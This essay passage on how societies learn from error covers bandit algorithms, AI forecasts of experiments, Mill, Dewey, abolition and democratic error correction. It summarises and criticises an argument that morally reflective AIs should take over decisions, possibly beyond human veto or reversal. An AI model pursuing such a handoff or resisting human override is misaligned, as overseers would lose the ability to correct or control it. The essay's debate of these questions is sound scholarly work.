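The city would not need a pilot if it could get the same information for free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone with coherent preferences should never turn down free information before making a decision. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) sets out the proof and finds an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson.

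The training programmes illustrate Good's reasoning. Suppose the city could learn, at no cost, whether the new programme would help one randomly chosen person, and then had to pick one programme for everybody. A success would raise its estimate of the new programme's success rate to 67%, and a failure would lower it to 33%. The two results are equally likely, so without the observation the city can expect a 50% success rate from either programme. With the observation, it can choose the new programme after a success and the old one after a failure, for an expected average of 58%. The general proof works the same way, because choosing the best option separately for each possible result gives an average at least as high as choosing one option for all of them.

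The information is worth nothing if no possible result would change the decision. The theorem also assumes that people assign exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who will say only that a programme's chance of success is between 30% and 70%.

Good's theorem is about the value of information and doesn't show that error itself is valuable. If the city could learn as much from a free source as from a pilot, the pilot's errors would be a waste. Defenders of error therefore need to show that free sources are sometimes inadequate.

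Differences between people are one such source. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies greedy rules that take each person's characteristics into account. Suppose the new programme seems to suit people under 40 but not older people. A greedy city will keep giving the new programme to people under 40 and the old one to everyone else, so it will keep getting results from both without ever choosing a programme in order to learn.

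Bastani and colleagues proved that with two options, a greedy rule of this kind can learn as fast in the long run as rules that explore deliberately. Their proof requires success to depend on people's characteristics in a simple way, such as a straight-line relationship with age. It also requires covariate diversity, which means that whatever the city currently believes, the people for whom each option looks best must still vary in every characteristic that matters. Bastani and colleagues also cite a test by other researchers in which a greedy rule outperformed a wide range of exploring rules on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

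The straight-line requirement matters because it lets the city use the results of 25-year-olds to estimate how a programme would work for 60-year-olds. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy rules fail in almost every case if the city can assume only that similar people get similar results. A city that doesn't know which situation it is in can use Greedy-First, a procedure designed by Bastani and colleagues. It begins greedily, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and starts to explore only if they are not.

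Even with a successful greedy rule, the city will misplace some people while its estimates are rough, and its regret will still grow with the logarithm of the number of people. Natural variation only removes the need to make these errors on purpose.

### Predicting the experiment

Past experiments can also provide information. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) covers 47 pairs of a policy and an outcome, such as cash transfers and school enrolment, and predicts each study's result from the other studies of the same pair. The median error was 0.093 standard deviations, which is a little under 5 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, like success in the training programme.

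AI now seems to do better than this, though the comparison is rough because it was tested on a different set of studies. Vivalt gave language models the plans that researchers had registered before running their experiments and asked the models to predict the effects. The test used only results that came out after each model's knowledge cutoff. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, or less than 3 points on the same yes-or-no scale. Always predicting the average effect found in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082 on the same questions.

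Nearly all of the experiments were randomised, so these questions test whether a model can predict a policy's effect, which most questions in forecasting contests don't. The models also judged their own uncertainty fairly well. They gave ranges that should have contained the true result 80% of the time, and the ranges did so 75% to 83% of the time for every model except the oldest.

Tests of older models revealed several weaknesses that would matter to a government. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But they were also about twice as large as the real effects, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University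 of Technology. A city that relied on such predictions might choose the right programme from a list but overestimate its benefits and pay far too much for it.

Newer models' forecasts are much less exaggerated. In Vivalt's sample, the line relating real effects to Astra's forecasts had a slope of 0.86. A slope of 1 would mean no exaggeration on average.

Behaviour may be harder to predict than opinion. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small, older models to simulate nearly 60,000 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were almost as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple regressions. Yet the models' estimates of how much the messages changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. The models' errors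 were larger for what people did than for what they believed or supported. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11), but among one model's simulated participants the correlation was 0.39 or higher, depending on the prompt. The models seem to have overestimated how much people act on their beliefs.

Li and Ji also tried choosing prompts by how realistic the simulated answers were, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. This usually made the estimated effects less accurate. In the most extreme case, a model's error for action rose from 8 points to 44. A government that judged its simulation this way could therefore become more confident in it as its estimates got worse.

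Policies that work differently for different people pose a further problem. *The AI interviewer* reports a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), an automated method predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy but performed poorly on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Governments are especially likely to disagree about what to do on these subjects.

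A city can use forecasts like these without running its own trials, but much of the information behind them comes from trials that other people went through, including trials of things that did not work. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) improved a model by training it on 210 past experiments with about 400,000 participants. On studies outside its training data, its predicted answers matched the real distribution 26% better than before. A society that stopped running experiments could use the existing results for a long time, but they would become less and less informative about new kinds of policy.

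### A greedy city with a good forecast

A forecast can make the greedy rule much safer. Suppose an AI predicts that the new training programme will help 60% of people, and the city gives this prediction as much weight as 30 observed successes and 20 failures. Astra's record in Vivalt's sample would justify about that much confidence if the city counts large errors more heavily than small ones. The city will then keep the new programme until failures among participants outnumber successes by 11. If the prediction is right, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)¹¹, or about 1.2%, and the expected loss falls from 66,700 successes to about 1,200. If the prediction is wrong and the true rate is 40%, the city will drop the programme after about 55 people and lose 5 or 6 successes.

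Now suppose the AI predicts 40% when the true rate is 60%. The greedy city never tries the new programme, so it loses 100,000 successes and gets no result that could correct the forecast. This error can last indefinitely, whereas the city would discover that a forecast was too optimistic by acting on it. For a greedy city, GPT-4's habit of exaggerating effects would therefore be less dangerous than a habit of understating them, at least for policies that are cheap to try.

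The city can protect itself by considering the range of a forecast as well as its middle. A programme with a predicted success rate of 45%, but a real chance of reaching 60%, may deserve a trial more than one that will almost certainly reach 48%. Lai and Robbins' upper confidence bound uses the same idea, and applying it would change many decisions. When Vivalt selected the top tenth of effects by the upper end of each forecast range instead of the average forecast, 21% to 40% of the selections changed, depending on the model.

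Vivalt recommends concentrating research where forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a decision. Predictions can also make the remaining experiments more efficient. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes statistical methods that combine a model's predictions with results from real people, and identifies when this makes estimates more precise. A city using these methods might need fewer participants to reach the same conclusion, but it would still need some whenever the forecast left serious doubt.

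### Waiting for the neighbours

A city could also leave the exploring to other cities. In 1932, the American judge Louis Brandeis praised this possibility, saying that a single state could serve as a laboratory without risk to the rest of the country. But if cities can copy each other's results, each has a reason to wait for another to go first. Rose-Ackerman (1980) argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that this free riding gives politicians who want to stay in office less incentive to experiment.

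*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) analyses the problem with a model of two districts. Each can run an experiment that costs k and succeeds with probability p, and a success is worth 1 to each district that adopts it. Suppose the districts have identical needs, p is 0.5 and k is 0.3. A district on its own would experiment, because the expected benefit of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3. But if its neighbour is already experimenting, a second experiment helps only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. This happens with probability 0.25, so the expected benefit is 0.25, which is less than the cost, and the district waits.

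The two districts together can then expect 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. If both had experimented, the chance of at least one success would have been 0.75, and they could have expected 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9. The two districts therefore explored too little between them, even though each acted sensibly.

Free riding can also distort which policies the districts try. In the model, a district that wants its neighbour to experiment may choose a policy the neighbour would dislike copying, even though this policy suits its own residents less well. A port city might build its training programme around shipping, for example, so that an inland city has to develop its own. Callander and Harstad find that moderately different districts can do better than very similar ones, because they are less tempted to free ride and so have less need to make their policies hard to copy.

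One remedy in Callander and Harstad's model is a policy tournament. The districts know that a central government will later impose one policy on both, and will favour a successful one. Each district then has a reason to succeed first and to choose a policy with wide appeal. Imposing one policy is wasteful in itself, because a district may have to give up a policy it prefers. It can also backfire when experiments usually succeed, since a district may then expect to lose its own successful policy or to inherit a good one without effort.

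A benevolent central government with enough power could order the best set of experiments. This is a good argument for large-scale optimal-outcome governance, because a system that served every city would take into account what all of them could learn from each trial. However, *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) finds that free riding can sometimes encourage variety, because a local government learns more from a unique experiment than from repeating its neighbour's. Strumpf's model puts the central government at a disadvantage by allowing it to consider only one experiment at a time. Real central governments often try different policies in different regions, and automated governance should make this easier.

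Free riding can happen over time as well as between places. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a series of self-interested agents who each make a few decisions and then leave. Every agent sees all the earlier results and has some reason to explore, because what she learns from one decision can improve her next. In the main model, the agents' combined exploration can still be too little. For any fixed number of decisions per agent, there is some chance that they all abandon the better option for good.

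The paper's examples are people using an AI or shopping online, but successive mayors who cared only about results during their own terms would face similar incentives. A mayor near the end of a term would have little reason to start a pilot whose benefits would go to a successor. Agents who never leave avoid this problem because each would eventually find the best option, even without help from the others.

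## How a society discovers that its aims are wrong

A pilot can show a city which of two training programmes helps more people, but only after the city has decided what counts as help. If it counts anyone who finds a job within six months as helped, a programme that pushes people into jobs they hate will look like a success. Further pilots using the same measure would only make the city better at pushing people into such jobs.

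The on-target society, which always hits its stated targets, is the most troubling of the three societies that never err. An all-knowing society has nothing left to learn, and a greedy one can correct itself by running some trials. An on-target society can run any number of trials and still keep the wrong target, because it judges every trial by that target. Suppose a thermostat holds a nursing home at 68 degrees although the residents would be healthiest at 72. The thermostat detects no error, whatever temperature is best for the residents, because it only compares the room's temperature with its setting.

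Residents of a home may know that it is too cold even when it meets its temperature target, and they may put on cardigans or complain to the manager. But if the manager also has a target for complaints, and meets it by making the complaint form longer, the records will wrongly suggest that the residents are comfortable and content. To discover that an aim is mistaken, somebody has to judge the results by a standard other than the aim itself. Philosophers disagree about whether people can find that standard by thinking or must first live by their aims and see what happens.

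### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of learning through experience. Mill first defends free discussion, arguing that anyone who silences an opinion assumes his own infallibility. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom Mill considered the best and most enlightened man of his time. Marcus was wiser and kinder than almost any other ruler, yet he persecuted the Christians to hold society together, because he sincerely believed it would fall apart without the old religion.

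Mill doubted that truth always prevails over persecution. He pointed out that the Reformation broke out at least 20 times before Luther and that the authorities crushed it every time. He thought a true opinion's only advantage was that people were likely to keep rediscovering it until circumstances let it survive. A society that is good at suppressing dissent may therefore keep a mistaken aim for centuries.

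Mill then extends the argument from opinions to ways of life. Since people are fallible, he wanted "different experiments of living", so that anyone who wished could test the worth of a way of life in practice. Custom is some evidence of what earlier people learned, but their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or it may not suit someone with a different character. He expected only a few people's experiments to improve on established practice, but everyone else could copy those few. (Mill also valued choice for what it does to the chooser's character, which is a separate argument.)

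He added the condition that people must experiment at their own risk and without harming others. Someone who joins a commune can meet this condition fairly easily, but a government that decides what schools are for cannot, because it tests its aims on everybody, including children and people who voted against those aims.

Mill did not say exactly what would count as a failed experiment. In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, Anderson (1991) looked for an answer in Mill's own life. According to Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, Anderson uses Mill's life as the model of how to test a conception of the good. Mill's father had brought him up on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in quantity. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working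 for came about at once. He realised that he would not, and sank into a long depression. Reading Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. On Anderson's reading, Mill's later theory, which ranked some pleasures above others in quality, could explain the crisis and offer a way out of it, while Bentham's could do neither.

Mill's breakdown is limited evidence against Bentham, because it happened to one man and overwork might explain it as well as bad philosophy does. Schliesser remarks that this kind of experiment is first-personal. Mill also suffered the consequences of an experiment that his father had designed, so even the model case does not quite meet the condition that people experiment at their own risk. But Mill made his discovery without having missed a target. He imagined complete success and found that he did not want it, and people in a society that is meeting its targets could ask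 themselves whether they would want it either.

### Values as hypotheses

The American philosopher John Dewey turned this into a general theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* explains, Dewey treated a judgement about value as a prediction that if people act in a certain way, they will value the consequences. They test the prediction by acting on it. For example, a woman who loves ice cream notices that it gives her a stomach ache. She considers giving it up or taking pills, then tries a lactose-free kind and likes it just as much. Her evidence is the stomach ache and the taste of the substitute, and she suffers the effects of the error herself.

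Dewey concluded that argument alone can never prove that something is valuable. At best, an argument that draws on experience can show that a value judgement is worth testing. He also warned that people never learn the consequences of trials they don't perform, so they may be missing better ways of living that nobody has imagined. The greedy city likewise never learns the results of the training programmes it doesn't try, so it may be missing better ones.

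Critics object that such a test needs a fixed final aim, because a stomach ache counts against ice cream only if the woman already cares about comfort. Dewey replied that people revise ends and means together. In another example, a walker on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log across it is narrow, her balance is bad, and a hungry-looking bear stands on the far side. She decides that the lake is not so attractive after all. She bases this decision on her fear of injury, but she could question that fear on another day, perhaps if she saw a child drowning in the lake. Dewey accepted that every judgement rests at some point on something a person simply values, but it need not be the same thing every time.

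Suppose a city's residents want faster traffic, then learn that it would require demolishing a neighbourhood. They might decide that they care less about traffic than they thought. Software that treats faster traffic as a fixed objective would instead look for the cheapest neighbourhood to demolish.

In Dewey's two examples, the woman had to eat the ice cream to discover her mistake, but the walker could change her mind without falling off the log, since she already knew what falls and bears can do. This difference matters for optimal-outcome governance because reasoning can replace a trial if somebody has already had the relevant experience. It is much less clear how often that is true of moral questions.

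### What abolition taught, and who paid for it

Anderson has since applied Dewey's ideas to the abolition of slavery. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) judges a moral change by the process that produced it, since historians might otherwise call it progress only because they agree with the new norms. If a society changed its norms through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new norms are better. She proposes two methods of discovery, experiments in living and the reduction of bias.

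Britain's slave economy was a success by the standards of the people who ran it. Sugar was the most profitable plantation crop. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", captained a slave ship. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of a lecture by Anderson, Newton raped, tortured and killed the people he transported, and although he was deeply religious he had no scruples about it. He looked back in horror only after a movement had begun to challenge the trade.

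John Newton had as much direct evidence of the slave trade's cruelty as any free man could have, and for years he learned nothing from it. This fits Mill's view that experience corrects people's mistakes only if they also discuss what it means.

The campaign that turned British opinion against slavery combined both. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes many pamphlets, sermons and pictures about slavery, petitions to Parliament from all over the country, and a boycott of sugar grown by slaves. The campaign stalled during the conservative reaction to the French Revolution, then revived because activists in Britain persisted and enslaved people overseas resisted. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

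In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson argues that debate among the powerful was not enough, because they tend to mistake their own interests for what is right. Her example is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who opposed slavery but wanted to end it so gradually that most slaves would have stayed in bondage for decades. He worried that immediate freedom would ruin the economy and the slaveholders. Yet he thought women should get equal rights at once, because any delay would continue to violate those rights.

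American slaveholders argued at length that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson counters that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. Slaves also broke tools and walked off plantations. Anderson holds that moral principles must be ones everyone could agree to live by, so she counts each act of resistance as evidence that slavery failed this test. Someone who thinks moral truth does not depend on agreement could still count the escapes as strong evidence of suffering.

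Countries that freed their slaves then had to find out what free labour would mean in practice. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments whose terms the freed people contested. Anderson argues that a society is more likely to correct its moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret the experiment. Planters and workers could draw opposite conclusions from the same results if planters measured freedom by sugar exports and workers measured it by the right to leave a bad employer.

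The colony of Georgia shows the danger of excluding the people a decision affects. Its founders in the 1730s meant it to be free of slaves, but Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* recounts how quickly the attempt collapsed. Elsewhere in the Americas, European labourers had insisted on tolerable working conditions and still died in great numbers. The colonists concluded that they needed slaves, which was the wrong moral conclusion to draw from a real experiment. The people who would suffer for this mistake had no part in interpreting the results.

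Slavery is therefore a poor example of the value of consequential errors. Nobody enslaved people to find out whether slavery was wrong, and those who suffered from it had not consented. They could have testified that it was wrong from the first day, so a government that listened sooner would have learned the same thing with far less suffering.

Abolition is also a single case. On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the historian Christopher Brown observes that slavery existed in many civilisations, but no moral campaign against it lasted or succeeded until the British one. He reasons that if abolition had been bound to happen, several movements should have arisen independently. Britain's timing may be partly due to the rise of industrial groups with no stake in slavery, as well as to moral learning. Dozens of societies lived with slavery for thousands of years without discovering that it was wrong,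 which suggests that living with an error is a slow and unreliable way to discover it.

### The case for handing over moral decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, thinks AI could do better. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He opens by quoting the end of Asimov's story and largely sides with Calvin, who welcomed the Machines' rule.

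He gives three reasons for a handoff. The first is virtue. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim directly at compassion and honour, so he sees no obvious limit to how good an AI's character could be. He would already prefer the decisions of Anthropic's AI, Claude, to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough to hold the office. The second is intelligence, because future governments will face very hard factual problems, such as how to share out the resources of space without wasting them on competition. The third is speed, because during very fast technological change some threats may need a response before any human could decide on one.

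He wants AIs to revise their values in response to moral argument, rather than simply carry out today's values. Carrying out today's values would amount to an on-target society on the largest possible scale, and he compares it to the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. He thinks the AIs should follow objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise act like a parliament in which each moral theory has as many seats as it would have supporters after careful reflection.

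He thinks a great deal depends on this choice. He guesses that a world run on a good compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steers by moral values would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of the best. He bases these guesses on the idea that small moral disagreements become enormous when people apply them to vast resources. For example, some philosophers think that adding any happy life makes the world better, while others think the life must reach a certain level of welfare. A universe full of barely happy people might be ideal on the first view and worse than an empty universe on the second.

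He argues that nearly every past society oppressed people or fought needless wars while thinking itself decent, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid grave wrongs. He suspects that we are wrong to ignore the suffering of wild animals, and that humans may one day mistreat conscious digital minds on a huge scale. He thinks reflective AIs would avoid such errors more reliably because they would reason more carefully than people do and would decide on explicitly moral grounds, whereas humans often do wrong without considering whether it is wrong.

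The handoff should wait until the AIs meet six conditions:

- Alignment means strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding other motives. This could come from good behaviour when they had a real chance to misbehave, or from research that reveals their motives directly.
- Philosophical aptitude means that they care about finding moral truths, sometimes disagree with people, and change their minds for good reasons. Professional philosophers could help to judge this.
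- No lock-in means that they stay willing to revise their values. Lock-in is a state in which nobody can in practice change a society's aims or institutions.
- Coherence means stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which he thinks current AIs lack.
- Intelligence must match the decisions. He would hand over most of them only once AIs were immensely more capable than people.
- Testing means that they have already made good decisions with lower stakes, such as running a company, and have advised humans on bigger ones.

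Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry that handing control to AIs would disenfranchise humans. He argues that if digital minds deserve political rights and vastly outnumber humans, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings. He adds that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also finds it plausible that democracy matters only for the quality of its decisions, and notes that few people object to denying children the vote. Even if political participation is valuable in itself, he thinks the stakes are large enough to outweigh that value.

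The argument from the number of digital minds fails if those minds never become conscious. Children are also an awkward comparison, because they grow up and get the vote.

Because of the risk of lock-in, he says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. But he points out that human rule carries the same risk, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. In a later discussion on Forethought's podcast, the speakers considered whether humans should keep the power to reverse a handoff or give it up deliberately, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. An AI that humans cannot overrule might be better protected from their bad impulses, but only the AI could correct its values if they were wrong.

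He also rejects a permanent hybrid in which AIs advise and humans decide. He says that giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would also use the veto in the wrong places, because they have already accepted the moral changes they found easy, and the errors that remain are likely to be the ones they least want to correct. An AI that told people to make sacrifices for wild animals would probably have no more effect than philosophers who tell them to stop eating meat.

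The chess comparison leaves out that people know Carlsen is better because even beginners can see him win. Moral questions have no such visible result, so when an AI disagrees with people about them, people need another way to tell insight from error. The test of running a company doesn't provide one, because profits measure how well an AI pursues an aim, not whether the aim is good.

### What argument can find

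Bentham's Bulldog addresses this problem in a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, and gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He says philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people can do it by thinking, without experiments. He also points out that humans know many things they can't check, for example that distant stars still exist after they pass out of view, and he sees no reason why an AI couldn't know such things too.

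One of his proposals is to have human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning. This would produce AIs slightly better than the philosophers, which would then grade the next generation. The proposal relies on people recognising better philosophy than they can write. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubted that such repeated self-grading would work well enough.

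Another proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to train AIs to reason in different ways, find out which way gives the best answers to questions that people can check, and then trust the AIs that reason that way on moral questions. AI's recent success in mathematics suggests that the part of this plan involving checkable questions is feasible. It is harder to know whether good mathematical reasoning carries over to ethics, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it might not if ethics depends on starting from the right intuitions.

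Argument could expose Condorcet's mistake without any new experience. Anderson found the bias by comparing Condorcet's writing on women with his writing on slaves, and an AI could have pointed out the inconsistency to Condorcet in seconds. But consistency would not have told him which view to change. He could have called for freeing the slaves at once, or for making women wait decades too. Bentham's Bulldog admits the same difficulty when he says that reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more coherent, leaving any false starting points in place.

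Experience offers little help with some moral questions, which only argument could settle, if anything can. For example, no experiment in living could show whether it is good to add barely happy people to the world. Those people could report that they were glad to be alive, but philosophers on both sides already accept that they would be.

Other questions depend on facts that do not exist until people live in a new way. Mill argued in a later book that nobody could know women's nature while everyone had seen them only under the rule of men. Planters in 1830 could likewise only guess how Jamaicans would choose to work once they were free. An AI might have predicted this better, but it would still have relied on records of how people had lived elsewhere, and such records are least helpful for arrangements that nobody has tried.

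Another of Bentham's Bulldog's answers has the same dependence. He says an AI that cannot feel pleasure or pain might not see why they matter, but it could pick up the relevant intuitions from human writing. Its moral knowledge would then come partly from people who had lived and suffered. Alternatively, he suggests building conscious AIs to do the moral thinking, which would give them experiences of their own.

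Anderson's method has a weakness too. It works best when the victims of an error can protest, for example through petitions or boycotts, and wild animals and people not yet born cannot. Whoever speaks for them has to rely mainly on argument, so Bentham's Bulldog's case is strongest for beings that cannot take part in human politics.

His proposal is compatible with experiments in living. An AI government persuaded by Dewey could let towns try different ways of life and pay attention to how residents felt about the results. This arrangement would differ from Anderson's ideal if residents supplied the evidence but had no say in interpreting it.

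People may also have good reason to want more than correct answers. Bentham's Bulldog complains that people rarely trust moral experts, and treats this as a reason to give AIs power and not just a voice. The philosopher Alison Hills defends part of this reluctance. She distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. A woman who gives up meat because a reliable friend says that eating it is wrong may know that it is wrong, but if she doesn't understand the reason, she can't explain it to anyone else or work out whether it applies to milk. If a city took its morals from an AI like this, the residents would act well as long as the AI was right, but they would have trouble noticing if it went wrong.

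### When everyone asks the same adviser

Residents might notice a mistake through their own experience if they gave that experience enough weight. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI could prevent this even while people keep collecting good evidence. Developers train AIs on what people write and prefer, and people then learn from the AIs. An AI can therefore repeat people's own opinions back to them, and the repetition can look like independent support.

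In one mathematical model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy but unbiased measurements. The people report their beliefs to the AI, which combines them and reports back. Nobody accounts for the AI's answer already including their own earlier opinions, so everyone counts the same evidence twice, then again in the next round.

Let n be the number of people, a the weight the AI gives to each person's reported confidence, and b the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means full trust. Each trip around the loop multiplies the influence of old opinions by

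n × a × b

If this product is greater than 1, the influence of old opinions grows exponentially, while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate. The chance results of the first few measurements then outweigh all later ones, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. If the product is 1 or less, people's own measurements eventually lead them to the truth.

With 100 people and weights of 0.1 on both sides, the product is exactly 1. If both weights rise to 0.2, the product is 4, so old opinions are amplified fourfold on every trip. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust each source less as a group grows, so a larger population does not automatically cross the threshold. They leave out forces that would counteract this amplification, such as fact-checking and AIs that learn about the world without relying on human opinion.

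This result poses a problem for the defense of error as a source of information. The people in the model keep gathering honest evidence, but above the threshold it does not help them. If the measurements stood for experiments in living, a society could run those experiments forever and still settle on a mistaken aim.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model each started with an opinion from a Reddit debating forum, on a topic such as whether population decline would be good for young people. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's opinions, and the 100 updated their views after consulting it. On all four topics, opinions started spread out and ended clustered near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the loop can make language models converge, but it is weak evidence about people, because the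 researchers told the copies how much to trust the expert and gave them no new facts from outside.

Their evidence from real users is harder to interpret. They studied 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and early versions of ChatGPT over about a year, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what the users wrote. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers then looked at the three dates when a newer version of a model replaced an older one. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downward all three times.

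When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People may also ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without coming to believe fewer things. The study gives some reason to look for lock-in but does not show that it has happened.

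In the model, people's distrust of moral advice can help them. Suppose the AI gives each of 100 people a weight of 0.2, but they give the AI only 0.04 because they prefer to make up their own minds about right and wrong. The product of these three numbers is 0.8, which is below the threshold, so the group eventually finds the truth. The stubbornness that Bentham's Bulldog sees as an obstacle would protect people from an adviser that only repeated their own opinions. It would also slow them down if the adviser did know better.

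His reflective AIs might avoid the loop, since they are supposed to reason for themselves rather than absorb current opinion. To check that they had found the truth, he suggests looking for agreement between AIs built by different companies or trained to reason in different ways. Such agreement would be good evidence if the AIs had reached their views independently. But if they had all learned from much the same human writing, or from one another's, they could all agree on something false for the same reason the people in the model did.

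## How political institutions correct their errors

A city can fail to correct a mistake even when its residents know something has gone wrong. Suppose the council moves a bus stop away from a clinic, and elderly patients start missing appointments. Somebody has to notice the missed appointments, trace them to the bus stop, and get the council to admit its mistake. The council then has to move the stop back, and its planners have to remember the episode when they next redraw a route.

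If each of these five steps independently worked 80% of the time, the city would complete all five only about a third of the time. It can sometimes skip a step, for example by moving the stop back without admitting a mistake. But if nobody connects the missed appointments to the bus stop, the council is unlikely to move it.

Some of the best-known defences of democracy are based on its ability to correct mistakes rather than on the quality of its decisions. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in the early 1830s, conceded in *Democracy in America* that aristocracies generally make better laws, since their rulers have more training and more time. According to the essay *Repairable Mistakes*, he thought the Americans' great privilege was being able to undo their errors. They could repeal a bad law, dismiss a poor official, or stop a failed local experiment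 before it became national policy.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper asked how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage and how to remove them without violence. He thought this was more useful than asking who should rule, as thinkers had done since Plato. On this view, elections can serve this purpose even if voters are poor judges of who would govern best.

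*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) extends this defence to a distant future of advanced AI and space settlement. It distinguishes optimal outcomes, the best states a society could reach, from optimal institutions, the arrangements most likely to move it towards better ones. Goldstein and Salib think people worried about the far future spend too much time on outcomes. They compare these people to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but did not foresee how markets and voters would respond. Nobody in the 19th century could have described those responses in detail.

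Goldstein and Salib favour markets and democracy because they expect these institutions to produce more value than any alternative. They therefore judge government by its results, as supporters of optimal-outcome governance do. Their disagreement with supporters of a handoff is mainly about which institutions get the best results.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Goldstein and Salib argue that correcting mistakes requires much less of voters than choosing well. Voters can see that things are going badly and vote the government out without recognising the best policy in advance, much as a patient can tell that a treatment isn't working without knowing which drug would. This is their reply to critics of democracy, who often point out that voters have little reason to study policy because a single vote almost never decides an election.

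This works for harms that people feel. But a city also errs, in the comparative sense, when it fails to offer something better, and residents rarely complain about lacking a service they have never imagined. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is tacit, like the feel for cotton that Asimov's buyers could not explain. In 1968 he described competition as a way to discover things that nobody would otherwise know. On a strong reading of this idea, some knowledge exists only once people have faced real options and chosen. For example, a woman who has never had a night bus may be unable to say how often she would pay two dollars to ride one.

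Goldstein and Salib apply Hayek's argument against central planning to AI. They accept that AI could combine information far better than any ministry has, but doubt that it could replace the choices through which people reveal or create that information. The argument counts against a planner that expects to work everything out beforehand, but it is weaker against one that is willing to experiment. For example, an AI could run a night bus for three months at several fares and see who rides at each fare.

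Voters also have trouble noticing harm that a government has prevented. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how votes in nearly all of America's 3,141 counties changed as federal disaster spending there changed, using the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and allowed for national swings, disaster damage and each county's previous vote.

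When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. At that rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project began and ended within one presidential term.

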